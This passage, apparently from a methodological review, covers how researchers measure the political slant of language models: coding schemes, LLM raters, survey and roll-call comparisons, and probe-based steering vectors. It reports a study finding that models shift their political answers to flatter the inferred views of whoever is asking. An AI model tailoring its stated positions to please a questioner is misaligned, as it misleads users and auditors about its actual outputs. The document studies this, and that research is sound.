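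Researchers can also use the survey to check coding methods. *Estimating Party Positions on Immigration* (2017) compares several methods on 285 manifestos. According to LSE EUROPP Blog's *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions* (2017), the older Manifesto Project data on immigration matched the Chapel Hill experts less well than a simple measure of how much each party wrote about the subject. Coders who read a whole manifesto and filled in a checklist did as well as those who coded each sentence, with less work. A checklist would suit steered essays too, since coders could record whether an essay supports stricter border controls, for example, without judging every sentence.

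Crowd coding uses many untrained readers instead of one trained coder. Kenneth Benoit and co-authors (2016) had online workers classify sentences from 18 British manifestos as economic policy, social policy or neither, and rate the policy sentences on a scale. Several workers rated each sentence, and the researchers averaged the ratings to place each manifesto. Political scientists rated the same sentences. Ncib (2025), in *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, notes that the two groups saw similar trends on economic policy but the experts consistently gave more extreme scores. A steered essay rated by a crowd would therefore look too moderate next to parties rated by experts.

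Averages are much more reliable than individual judgements. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, repeatedly split the human ratings in half and correlated the two sets of averages, with a standard correction for the smaller number of ratings in each half. The experts' economic scores had a reliability of 0.99 across all the British manifestos and 0.84 among Conservative ones. Le Mens and Gallego also recruited 597 people to each rate 30 tweets by members of Congress, without explaining what "left" and "right" meant. Reliability was 0.92 across all the tweets and 0.80 among Democrats' tweets.

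### Scaling by word counts

Before chatbots, researchers who wanted to avoid hand coding mostly counted words. Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003) introduced the best-known method, Wordscores, in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*. Wordscores starts from reference texts with known positions. Suppose a left-wing text at −1 uses "taxpayer" once per thousand words and a right-wing text at +1 uses it three times. An occurrence of the word then has a 75% chance of coming from the right-wing text, so the word scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. A new text's score is the average of its words' scores. Words like "the" score close to zero and make up much of any text, so raw text scores bunch together and researchers usually rescale them.

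Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that the count of word j in text i follows a Poisson distribution whose expected value is

exp(α<sub>i</sub> + ψ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>)

Here α<sub>i</sub> accounts for the length of the text and ψ<sub>j</sub> for how common the word is. θ<sub>i</sub> is the text's position, and β<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the word separates the two ends of the scale, like a bill's discrimination parameter in an ideal-point model. The method finds whichever dimension best explains the differences in vocabulary, and the researcher must determine whether that dimension is ideology.

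Text-based ideal points, a later method from Vafa and colleagues, are meant to separate slant from subject matter. The model estimates a neutral vocabulary for each topic and how that vocabulary shifts with the author's ideal point. On guns, for example, it might shift from "gun violence" towards "Second Amendment". O'Hagan and Schein cite Vafa and colleagues' finding that tweets are more useful for placing Democrats than for placing Republicans. They had the same difficulty with Republicans when they used GPT-3.5 to score senators' tweets. The Republicans' scores did not match the positions GPT-3.5 had given those senators until O'Hagan and Schein told it to reason before scoring.

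All three methods are risky for steered text because steering directly changes the odds of each word. In Tam's experiment, both versions of the model opposed packing the Supreme Court, but a word-count method could still score the two completions differently if their vocabulary differed. Wordfish has an additional weakness, because the main dimension it finds could be legal language if steered essays cite more statutes than unsteered ones. Methods that classify stances before scaling them are safer. Burnham reports that Semantic Scaling, which works this way, can distinguish policy preferences from feelings about one's own and the opposing party.

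### Language models as raters

Le Mens and Gallego gave a language model one sentence or tweet at a time and asked it for a number from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if the text had no political content. They averaged the numbers to get a position for the whole manifesto or politician. The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks from experts, crowds and roll-call votes. The method also worked for speeches to the European Parliament in ten languages. Accuracy fell when they submitted a whole manifesto in one prompt, but it fell only slightly when they combined a senator's tweets.

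On individual tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four or more human coders. Rating those 900 tweets cost £1,626 by hand and $1.50 with GPT-4. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the exercise with current models and put the cost of GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, at about two cents per thousand ratings. Researchers can therefore afford to rate every essay several times with different prompts and models.

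Another approach is to ask which of two items is more conservative. The Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into a scale by assuming that the chance that item i is judged more conservative than item j is logistic(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>), where s is each item's position. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare all 5,151 pairs of senators in the 116th Congress. The resulting scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 across all senators, but at only 0.649 among Republicans. ChatGPT ranked Mitch McConnell second most conservative, while DW-NOMINATE ranked him 38th.

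The gap between the two parties accounts for much of the 0.967 correlation. A rater could get a high correlation by doing little more than telling Democrats from Republicans, but a steering study may need ratings that distinguish a moderate conservative from a hardliner. Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT only each senator's name, party and state, so the experiment tested the model's existing knowledge of the senators. ChatGPT's ratings of anonymous essays would need a separate check.

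Pairwise comparison also takes about 20 times as many calls as rating each text once, and it tends to produce overconfident answers. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had GPT-6 Luna compare European parties, 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. If every probability is near 0 or 1, the answers can put texts in order but contain little information about the distances between them. Error-free roll-call votes have the same limitation.

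Ncib tested 12 models and variants on the economic sentences in the British manifestos. GPT-4o's scores had the highest correlation with the experts' scores, at 0.97. Smaller models fine-tuned on 1,000 expert-coded sentences reached between 0.76 and 0.86, but their correlations were much lower within individual parties. For Labour's manifestos, two of them, POLITICS and RoBERTa Base, had correlations of only 0.25 and −0.26. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.98 for Labour but only 0.09 for the Conservatives.

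These within-party figures are very uncertain because each party has only six manifestos. With six points, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.78 to 0.84. When Ncib used the crowd's ratings as the benchmark, GPT-4o's correlation for the Conservatives was 0.84. The results show that a high overall correlation is poor evidence of accuracy within a party, but they don't show that GPT-4o scores Conservative manifestos inaccurately or that RoBERTa ranks Labour's in reverse.

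Ncib also found that DistilBART, which had no training on the task, appeared to rely heavily on party labels, so it could rate a steered essay as left-wing because the essay mentions Labour, even critically. When Ncib applied POLITICS, a model fine-tuned on manifestos, to speeches in the House of Commons, the model's F1 score for right-wing sentences fell from 0.49 to 0.26. Chatbot essays differ from manifestos at least as much as speeches do, so a rater that works on manifestos needs to be tested again before it scores steered text.

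Golub and Padó trained models on 1,005 manifestos from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on 147 later ones. The best rank correlations with the published scores were 0.88 for RILE and 0.84 for GAL-TAN. Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, reached only 0.67 and 0.53 without training on the task. Golub and Padó treat these results as a baseline because they used one simple prompt and did not try to improve it. They also cite work by Benoit and colleagues (2025) in which language models agreed strongly with expert placements but only moderately with Manifesto Project codes. A rater validated against one of these benchmarks may therefore do badly on the other.

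Even the best models' scores were too close to zero, mostly because the models misclassified more than 30% of right and left sentences. Rank correlation doesn't detect this, since the order of the manifestos can stay the same. The second text in the table above has 20 right, 40 left and 40 other sentences. If a rater mistakes 30% of both the right and left sentences for "other", RILE goes from −20 to −14, while the log ratio remains −0.68. A steering study that used RILE with this rater would underestimate the shift by almost a third. The log ratio stays accurate only if the error rate is the same for right and left sentences, which researchers would have to check.

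### When one model scores another

These tests mostly used text written by people. When one language model scores another's steered essay, the result can be circular, because both models have learned from similar text which phrases go with which party. Suppose a steering vector makes the steered model mention taxpayers and red tape more often. The scoring model may then rate the essay as more conservative even if it recommends the same policy as before.

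O'Hagan and Schein gave a model a score on an ideological scale and asked what policies a lawmaker with that score might support. A second model then scored the answers. Across 18 issues, its scores were surprisingly consistent with the original ones. This shows that the models share an idea of what a score of +3 means, but they could both have the same wrong idea of conservatism. Their shared idea may well be right, given how accurately such models place real politicians' tweets, but we can't conclude that from their agreement alone.

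Using a different type of rater only partly solves the problem. Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, trained classifiers on Bundestag speeches and on parties' official answers to an online voting guide. They labelled the speeches using each party's applause and heckling in the official record. On 33 newspapers not used in training, the best classifier's scores differed from public ratings by an average of 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. The training labels come from political behaviour, which is an advantage over asking a chatbot for them. But the team also had Llama 3.1 rewrite each training text in five styles, so a language model wrote most of the text the classifiers learned from.

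The better remedy is to have people rate a sample without knowing where each text came from. The sample should mix essays from the steered model, the unsteered model and a placebo version with passages of similar length on the same topics by real parties or politicians. Researchers should remove party names and distinctive formatting from all of them. Coders may still recognise chatbot prose, so researchers should ask them at the end to guess which texts a machine wrote. The real passages give the ratings a reference point, since the parties or politicians who wrote them already have positions on CHES or DW-NOMINATE.

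Each text needs more than a few coders, because if a good language model is as accurate as four people, the average of three human ratings is too noisy to check it on any single text. Researchers should also compare human and machine ratings separately for each version of the model, because pooling strongly left-steered and right-steered essays almost guarantees a high correlation, for the same reason that pooling Democrats and Republicans does.

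Researchers can use the human ratings to correct a language model's ratings. Suppose that, by the model's ratings, steering moved the full set of essays 12 points to the right on a 100-point scale. In the blind sample, which should be random, the shift is 13 points by the model's ratings and 8 by the human coders'. The model's ratings overstate the shift by 5 points in the sample, so the best estimate for the full set is 7 points.

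## Where unsteered models land on human scales

A steering effect is a change from a baseline, so its size depends on the unsteered model's starting position and how stable that position is. Most chat models give left-of-centre answers to political questions. How far left they appear depends on the comparison group, the questions, and even who the models infer is asking.

### Models beside legislators, justices and voters

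Aldahoul and colleagues gave 43 models the same items as three groups of Americans. They told each model to play a role, such as a member of the House or a voter in a survey, and turned off randomness in its word choice.

For Congress, the study used 1,221 floor votes since 2007. It excluded procedural and committee votes because a model would need too much context to understand them. The models answered yea, nay or abstain to a description of each bill, and the study ran W-NOMINATE on the models and 1,327 legislators together. On the first dimension, which separates the parties, the models fell to the left of the typical Republican and filled nearly the whole gap between the parties. The second dimension is harder to interpret because the study contradicts itself. It calls most models liberal on this dimension, but also describes the upper end as conservative and places most models above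 the Republicans.

The Supreme Court scale comes from a one-dimensional IRT model fitted to 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026, with Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg fixing the direction. Every language model was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. The most liberal, including Llama 3.1 8B, which many steering experiments use, were to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. This scale deserves less trust than the congressional one. Only 16 of the 56 voters are justices and the other 40 are language models, so the language models largely determine the estimated properties of the cases. In addition, 305 of the cases have no recorded votes by individual justices.

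The comparison with voters used 46 policy questions that the Cooperative Election Study put to 60,000 people in 2022. Scores came from principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variation (here 32%). Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored below zero. GPT-4o and several others were to the left of the average strong Democrat, while the most conservative models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

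The same models therefore look moderate compared with legislators and strongly liberal compared with voters. Their ranking also changes between the two tests. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models on the bills and one of the most liberal on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. A researcher who wants to steer a "liberal" model to the right would choose a different model depending on the test.

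### What scattered votes mean for a roll-call test

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how consistently each person or model takes one side. They coded each answer as +1 or −1 and calculated the variance, which is 4p(1 − p) when a share p of the answers falls on one side. The variance is 0 when all answers fall on the same side and 1 when they are evenly split. On the survey, the two sides are the conservative and liberal answers. For legislators and justices, the measure is based on how often they vote with most of their own party or bloc. For models on bills and cases, it is based on how often they match the Republican side's majority rather than the Democratic side's.

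| | Typical variance | Implied split |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 0.19 | 95 to 5 |
| Justices | 0.30 | 92 to 8 |
| Models on the survey | 0.60 | 82 to 18 |
| Strong partisans on the survey | 0.61 | 81 to 19 |
| Models on bills | 0.66 | 79 to 21 |
| Median voter on the survey | 0.79 | 73 to 27 |
| Models on court cases | 0.99 | 55 to 45 |

These figures help explain why models look moderate in one setting and extreme in another. Someone who takes the same side about 80% of the time is as consistent as a strong partisan in the general public, but would be unusually inconsistent for a member of Congress.

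The team describes the models' votes on both bills and cases as an essentially even split, and suggests that the text rarely makes the political direction obvious. That description is right for the cases, but on bills the variance of 0.66 is close to what the same models show on the survey. Even the 79-to-21 split is hard to interpret, because majorities of both parties support many bills, and a model's approval of such a bill reveals little about its slant. Unanimous court cases have the same problem.

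Scatter of this kind can hide a real steering effect. Suppose a model recognises the political direction of 30% of the bills in a test and votes more or less at random on the rest. If steering raises its share of conservative votes from 20% to 80% on the bills it recognises, its overall share rises only from 41% to 59%. The 60-point shift is reduced to 18 points, and the model looks like a centrist before and after. The bills' discrimination parameters don't correct for this, because they are estimated from the votes of legislators who knew what they were voting on.

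Some positions may be artefacts of the answer format. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, was one of the most liberal models on the bills. But when the team shuffled the order of "yay", "nay" and "abstain" on bills from one Congress, its answers were no more consistent than chance. A simpler count of how often each model agreed with each party in that Congress puts it among the most Republican-leaning.

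Researchers can still use roll calls if they screen the bills first. They could ask the unsteered model which party mostly supported each bill, keep the ones it gets right, and present every bill with the options in several orders. But the bills they keep may be the ones with the clearest partisan cues, so a steered model could match a Republican's votes by recognising which party supported a bill and ignoring the policy. Adding a summary of each bill's provisions and costs would keep more of the difficult bills in the test.

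### Wording and issues

Aldahoul and colleagues tried five other versions of the prompt to check whether the survey results depended on its wording. They compared answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.77 when they changed the verb in "pretend you are a U.S. voter", 0.72 when they dropped the role, and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer as a language model.

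The team concludes that its estimates are not artefacts of the wording, which seems fair for the general lean but less so for individual answers. If "support" and "oppose" are about equally common, a kappa of 0.77 means that roughly five of 46 answers change when the researcher replaces one verb. A steering vector that changes five answers may therefore not have had more effect than a synonym would. The averages also cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the items in every version. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no usable comparison in any version.

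Models' positions also vary widely between issues, which overall scores don't show. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, the median voter is at about 0.3. Mistral Large scored 0.84 on policing and −0.46 on immigration. Across all models and issues, about half of positions were left of the average strong Democrat, but only about 3% were right of the average strong Republican. The models' liberal positions are therefore more extreme than the conservative ones that offset them.

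Issue scores can change a lot from one set of questions to another. Without any steering, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.94 on immigration with the 2022 questions and −0.04 with the 2024 ones, a difference nearly as large as the one between the parties. Only four questions covered immigration in 2022, so one or two answers can change the score a lot. To show that steering changed a model's position on a single issue, researchers will need many more questions about it.

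More forceful changes to the prompt have larger effects. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international disputes. They asked each question directly, with an opposing argument, with arguments for both sides, with the framing reversed, or in a local language. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19, and translation was the most effective way to change a stance. These counts probably overstate the models' consistency, since some questions, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, leave little room for a change of stance.

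### What instruction tuning adds

A base model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests the way its developers want. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, asking each question ten times with the options in both orders.

On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored near the centre, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored −1.73. The tuned versions all scored around −2.75, close to the average of −3.06 for strong Democrats. Qwen moved the most, by 3.4 points, and Llama the least, by 1.0. The 2024 questions produced similar results. The team dropped Mistral Nemo because its base version always chose whichever option came first.

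A base model can score near the centre without holding moderate positions. Qwen's base version gave the conservative answer to 46% of the questions and had a variance of 1.00, the highest possible. After tuning, 20% of its answers were conservative and its variance was 0.63. Tuning seems to have made the model's positions more consistent as well as moving them left. Steering a base model to the right may therefore require making its answers more consistent, while steering a tuned model requires overcoming an existing pattern.

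Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found that tuning had a less uniform effect. They showed a model 60 answers from an elected Swiss politician and had it predict the politician's response to another statement. They repeated this for a sample of politicians and compared the predicted share of "yes" answers with the real share. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap across seven statements was 9.2 percentage points before tuning and 9.4 after, but the direction of the gap sometimes flipped. For example, the base version overestimated by 21 points the share who agreed that a parent should stay home with a child, while the tuned version underestimated it by about 26.

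The two findings are compatible because Aldahoul and colleagues measured a model's default answers, while Haller and colleagues measured how well it predicts someone whose views it has already seen. A model can lean left by default and still predict a conservative's answers accurately. Haller and colleagues' method is also less sensitive to wording. Without the politicians' answers, Llama 3.1 8B switched from "no" to "yes" between two paraphrases of a statement that innocent people need not fear state security measures.

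### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

Aldahoul and colleagues changed both the comparison group and the items, so their results can't separate the effects of the two changes. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used the same six Swiss parties as reference points for two tests.

Barmettler gave 66 models Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament. All the models landed in a narrow region left of the parliamentary centre. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether it was open predicted its position.

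The second test used 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler asked nine leading models to read the government's summary of each referendum and vote yes or no, then compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. The main analysis uses eight of the models because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions.

On Smartvote, the models mostly agreed less with parties further to the right, with an average rank correlation of −0.77 between a party's position and its agreement with the model. On the referendums, the average was +0.34, and most models agreed more with the centrist party Die Mitte than with any other. The correlation rose for all eight models. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 6 for the centre-right FDP. Part of that drop may come from the switch from four possible answers to two, but this wouldn't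 explain why the party with the highest agreement changed.

Barmettler also reports that a model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether its referendum votes leaned left or right. The correlation was −0.25, but with eight models the true value could plausibly be between about −0.8 and 0.55. So the evidence that models as a group look more centrist on referendums is much stronger than the evidence that the two tests rank them differently.

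One explanation is that some models tend to vote against change. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that usually votes no will disagree with them more, whatever its slant. But the other six models showed no significant preference for yes or no, so this can't be the whole explanation.

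Barmettler describes Smartvote as abstract and the referendums as concrete, and suggests that models endorse progressive principles but support progressive proposals less readily when the trade-offs are clear. However, some Smartvote questions are concrete too, such as whether to introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote prompts also gave arguments for and against, while the referendum summaries in the main analysis did not.

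Another possible explanation is that the models remember the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, and it may have seen many of the results during training. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, but the two models reported in detail had only eight such votes each. Barmettler argues that remembering results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if the centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that remembers the results will agree with them most. Testing models on referendums that haven't happened yet would show whether memory explains the agreement.

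Tests of steering should include both opinion questions and votes on actual proposals, because a vector derived from opinion questions might move a model's questionnaire score without changing its votes. The language of the test should also stay the same before and after steering, because a model's answers can depend on the language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only half.

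### Why Political Compass scores are a weak yardstick

The best-known criticism of the Political Compass Test in this field is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). It found that most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the test's four options, and that answers changed substantively without that pressure. Answers also changed when the researchers forced the choice in a different way, paraphrased the statements, or let models reply at length. The study used older models, but later work has confirmed this sensitivity and identified problems in the test itself.

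In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues recovered the test's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 randomly completed questionnaires to its website and fitting a linear model to the scores. The model predicted the scores of held-out questionnaires almost perfectly. Of the 62 statements, 18 affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. One statement, about restricting the power of multinationals to create monopolies, affects neither.

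Each economic statement carries more weight than a social one because there are fewer of them. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, on a scale from −10 to 10, compared with 0.47 for a social statement. Two such changes can therefore look like a sizable steering effect. Random answering alone gives the economic score a standard deviation of about 2 points.

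A score near zero is ambiguous for the same reason. A model that guesses at random will average out at the centre, and so will one that always picks the first option if the researchers rotate the order. If a steering vector damages a left-leaning model enough to make it answer at random, the model's score will move right, which a researcher could easily mistake for moderation. The centre also has no fixed political meaning, because the makers have barely revised the statements since 2001 and the zero point isn't the average of any real population.

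The 300 test configurations that Debevc and colleagues used for each model also make it possible to separate two sources of noise. If C is the score and s is a configuration of wording, language and format, then

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

A model's score is uncertain because its answers can vary when the prompt stays fixed and its expected score can move when the prompt changes. A study that asks the same question a hundred times in the same words measures only the first kind of variation, so its error bars can be far too narrow. Researchers need to vary the prompt both before and after steering to show that the effect isn't specific to one version of the prompt.

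### Adapting to the person asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models adjust their answers to the person asking, as people are known to do with survey interviewers. They gave six models the Political Compass, a typology quiz from the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 most partisan survey questions, changing only how the person asking described themselves.

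With no description of the questioner, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 questions. That range fell to 14% to 43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85% to 93% when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the Compass, a scale that steering studies use to demonstrate success, one sentence describing the questioner as conservative moved five of the six models from left of centre to right of centre.

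Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models lean left by default partly because they assume the questioner wants left-leaning answers. In an open-ended check, 94% of the replies described the likely questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer the default questioner wanted on the 30 most partisan questions, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a self-described progressive.

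Their other results suggest that this accounts for only part of the lean. Introducing the questioner as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers to the 30 questions to the right by only about 0.03 on a distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative introduction. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to a left-wing academic, introducing a retiree should have made more difference. The models may also treat an ordinary American as someone who wants Democratic answers, but that assumption would then apply to people in general, not specifically to auditors.

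By the distance measure, the conservative cue shifted the model eight times as far as the progressive cue. This difference is also hard to interpret, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions can't move much further left. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge this limit, which also applies to steering studies. A vector that moves a model further right than left therefore hasn't necessarily captured conservatism better.

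A steering vector might work by changing the model's inference about who is asking. For example, a direction learned from Republican speeches could lead the model to infer that the user is a Republican and answer accordingly. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model to describe the questioner, and by repeating the test with liberal, conservative and unidentified questioners. If the steered model still gives liberal answers to a liberal questioner, its new slant is less general than a single test would suggest.

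### How much of the lean survives

Defenders of these tests can reply that the instruments mostly give similar results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* makes this argument for the Compass, and some of the critics' data support it. All six of Törnberg and Schimmel's models leaned left on all three instruments. The Compass result is especially hard to attribute to models agreeing with everything, since Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 right-wing statements in it and only 20 left-wing ones. Most of the models Debevc and colleagues tested also leaned left and libertarian on average across the 300 configurations.

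The liberal lean also appears when models answer questions from real users. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that Americans had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three other language models then rated the answers. Most answers were rated neutral, but all five models gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, by margins of 7 to 24 percentage points. The three raters often disagreed with each other.

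This agreement is good evidence of which way models lean on opinion questions, but much weaker evidence of how far, which is what a steering study needs to know. Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2%, so comparisons between models on one instrument may be fairly safe. But GLM 5 Turbo moved from one end of the ranking to the other on another instrument, so these comparisons don't always carry over. A researcher can reasonably expect an unsteered chat model to start left of centre on a survey, but has to measure how far left using the same items, wording and questioner as in the test of the steered version.

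## Steering vectors learned from roll-call scores

Kim and colleagues tied political steering to a recognised scale by using lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores as training labels for their probes. The resulting vectors change the slant of a model's essays, but it is less clear how far they capture ideology rather than party or reputation.

### From names to a direction

The method starts with 552 prompts, one for each person in the 116th Congress (2019–2021), counting replacements, non-voting delegates and the president. Each prompt asks for a statement by the named politician and begins the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". Kim and colleagues record the activation of every attention head at the end of this text in three chat models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Each model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of 32 heads, so each prompt yields 1,024 activations per model, each a vector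 of 128 numbers.

They then fit a separate probe to each head. If y<sub>i</sub> is lawmaker i's score on the first DW-NOMINATE dimension and x<sub>i</sub> is the head's activation, the probe's weights θ minimise

Σ(y<sub>i</sub> − θ·x<sub>i</sub>)² + λ|θ|²

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. This method, ridge regression, helps when there are 128 weights to estimate from only a few hundred lawmakers. Setting λ to 1 instead of 0 raised the best Llama 2 head's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.85.

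Those accuracy figures are rank correlations on lawmakers who were not in the probe's training data. The team split the lawmakers randomly into two halves, trained the probe on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlations to between 0.86 and 0.89. Non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, so a linear direction seems to capture most of the information a probe can extract from these heads.

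With over a thousand heads to choose from, the best one will look good partly by luck. To measure how much luck could contribute, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, and the best head's correlation fell to about 0.15. They also cubed the scores, which keeps the lawmakers in the same order, and the rank correlation stayed near 0.84. Replacing each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times along the scale, reduced it to about 0.55. The lower correlations for the shuffled and sine-transformed scores show that the probes can't fit arbitrary labels equally well.

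### Party and ideology in the training labels

These checks don't separate ideology from party, because the two are nearly the same variable in the modern Congress. According to Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022), every House Democrat has scored to the left of every House Republican since 2002, and the same has been true in the Senate since 2004. In 2021–22, the average House Democrat scored about −0.38 and the average House Republican nearly 0.51.

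A simple calculation shows how well party alone could predict the scores. Suppose the parties are equal in size and have those averages, and scores within each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.13, the spread among the first-term Democrats in Lewis's list of scores. The table compares the share of variation that party would explain with the share that Llama 2's best head explained.

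| Label | Best Llama 2 head | Party alone |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Score cubed | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| sin(10 × score) | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Shuffled scores | 0.02 | 0 |

Party alone would predict the original scores better than the probe does, and the cubed scores about as well. It would also partly predict the sine label, because the two party averages happen to fall on opposite sides of the sine wave.

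Judging by the rank correlations, the probes probably pick up some differences within the parties. If a probe separates two equal-sized parties perfectly and its ordering within each party has a rank correlation of r with the true order, the overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r, so an overall correlation of 0.85 implies an r of about 0.4. But the headline figure mostly reflects how well the probes separate Democrats from Republicans, and Kim and colleagues don't report results for each party separately.

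A steering direction that separates the parties can capture differences besides ideology, such as region, vocabulary or which party holds the White House. Pushing a model toward the Republican end should make its text more typically Republican, but not always more conservative. For example, a Republican who wants to abolish farm subsidies on free-market grounds is to the right of much of the party on that issue but sounds less like a typical member.

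Some of the labels are also doubtful as measures of ideology, because left-wing protest votes made some NOMINATE scores in the 116th Congress too moderate. Lewis's list has Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at −0.330 and Ilhan Omar at −0.296, close to the average first-term Democrat, while Lauren Underwood is at −0.594. A probe that placed Ocasio-Cortez to the left of Underwood would therefore be scored as less accurate. Fowler and Lewis's correction for protest votes could supply better labels. It covers the House from 1889 to 2022, according to UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*.

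Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a probe on Democrats only and testing it on Republicans. Because party doesn't vary within either group, the probe couldn't succeed by detecting it. If a direction learned from the differences between Democrats such as Joe Manchin and Elizabeth Warren also placed Susan Collins to the left of Rand Paul, that would be much stronger evidence that it represents ideology. An easier version would subtract each party's average from its members' scores and train on what remains.

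### Names and reputations

Each prompt contains a lawmaker's name and little else, so a probe might be picking up facts about that person that the model memorised during training. Kim and colleagues raise this concern and test it with 400 news outlets. They had each model begin a statement by each outlet, applied the probes without retraining them, and compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media. Ad Fontes has articles rated by panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. The rank correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

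News outlets don't vote in Congress, so this transfer is good evidence that the probes do more than retrieve memorised DW-NOMINATE scores. It is much weaker evidence against the broader worry that they retrieve memorised political reputations, since Fox News has a reputation just as Rand Paul does, and the model may have memorised both. The result shows that the model represents the reputations of politicians and outlets along a similar direction.

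A control experiment by Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, suggests that the name in the prompt accounts for most of the probes' score. Nourji first reproduced the 0.854 for Llama 2 and obtained 0.881 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.833 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The control kept the same names but asked the models only to reverse the letters in each one. Probes trained on these activations still reached 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692, respectively. The formula above gives 0.75 for a ranking that places everyone in the correct party but orders the members of each party at random.

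The political prompt added between 0.08 and 0.20 to the correlation, and the most predictive heads differed somewhat between the two tasks. Asking for a political statement therefore seems to bring out information that the name alone doesn't. Nourji concludes that the probes partly detect associations with a politician's identity and shouldn't be taken to isolate an abstract ideology.

Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, interprets the overlap more favourably. Zhang applied a probe trained on text prompts to images processed by Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both. Its readings correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54 for 550 official portraits and, after averaging by member, at 0.58 for 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter. Zhang accepts that the model may recognise some of the faces and that the scores are strongly correlated with party, but argues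 that identity, party and ideology share one direction inside the model. (Zhang also used such vectors to steer simulated votes and rewriting, which is a separate test.)

These models may well organise political information that way. But a shared direction is a problem for measurement, because if mentioning a famous person can change the reading without any statement of policy, the reading can't establish what position a text takes.

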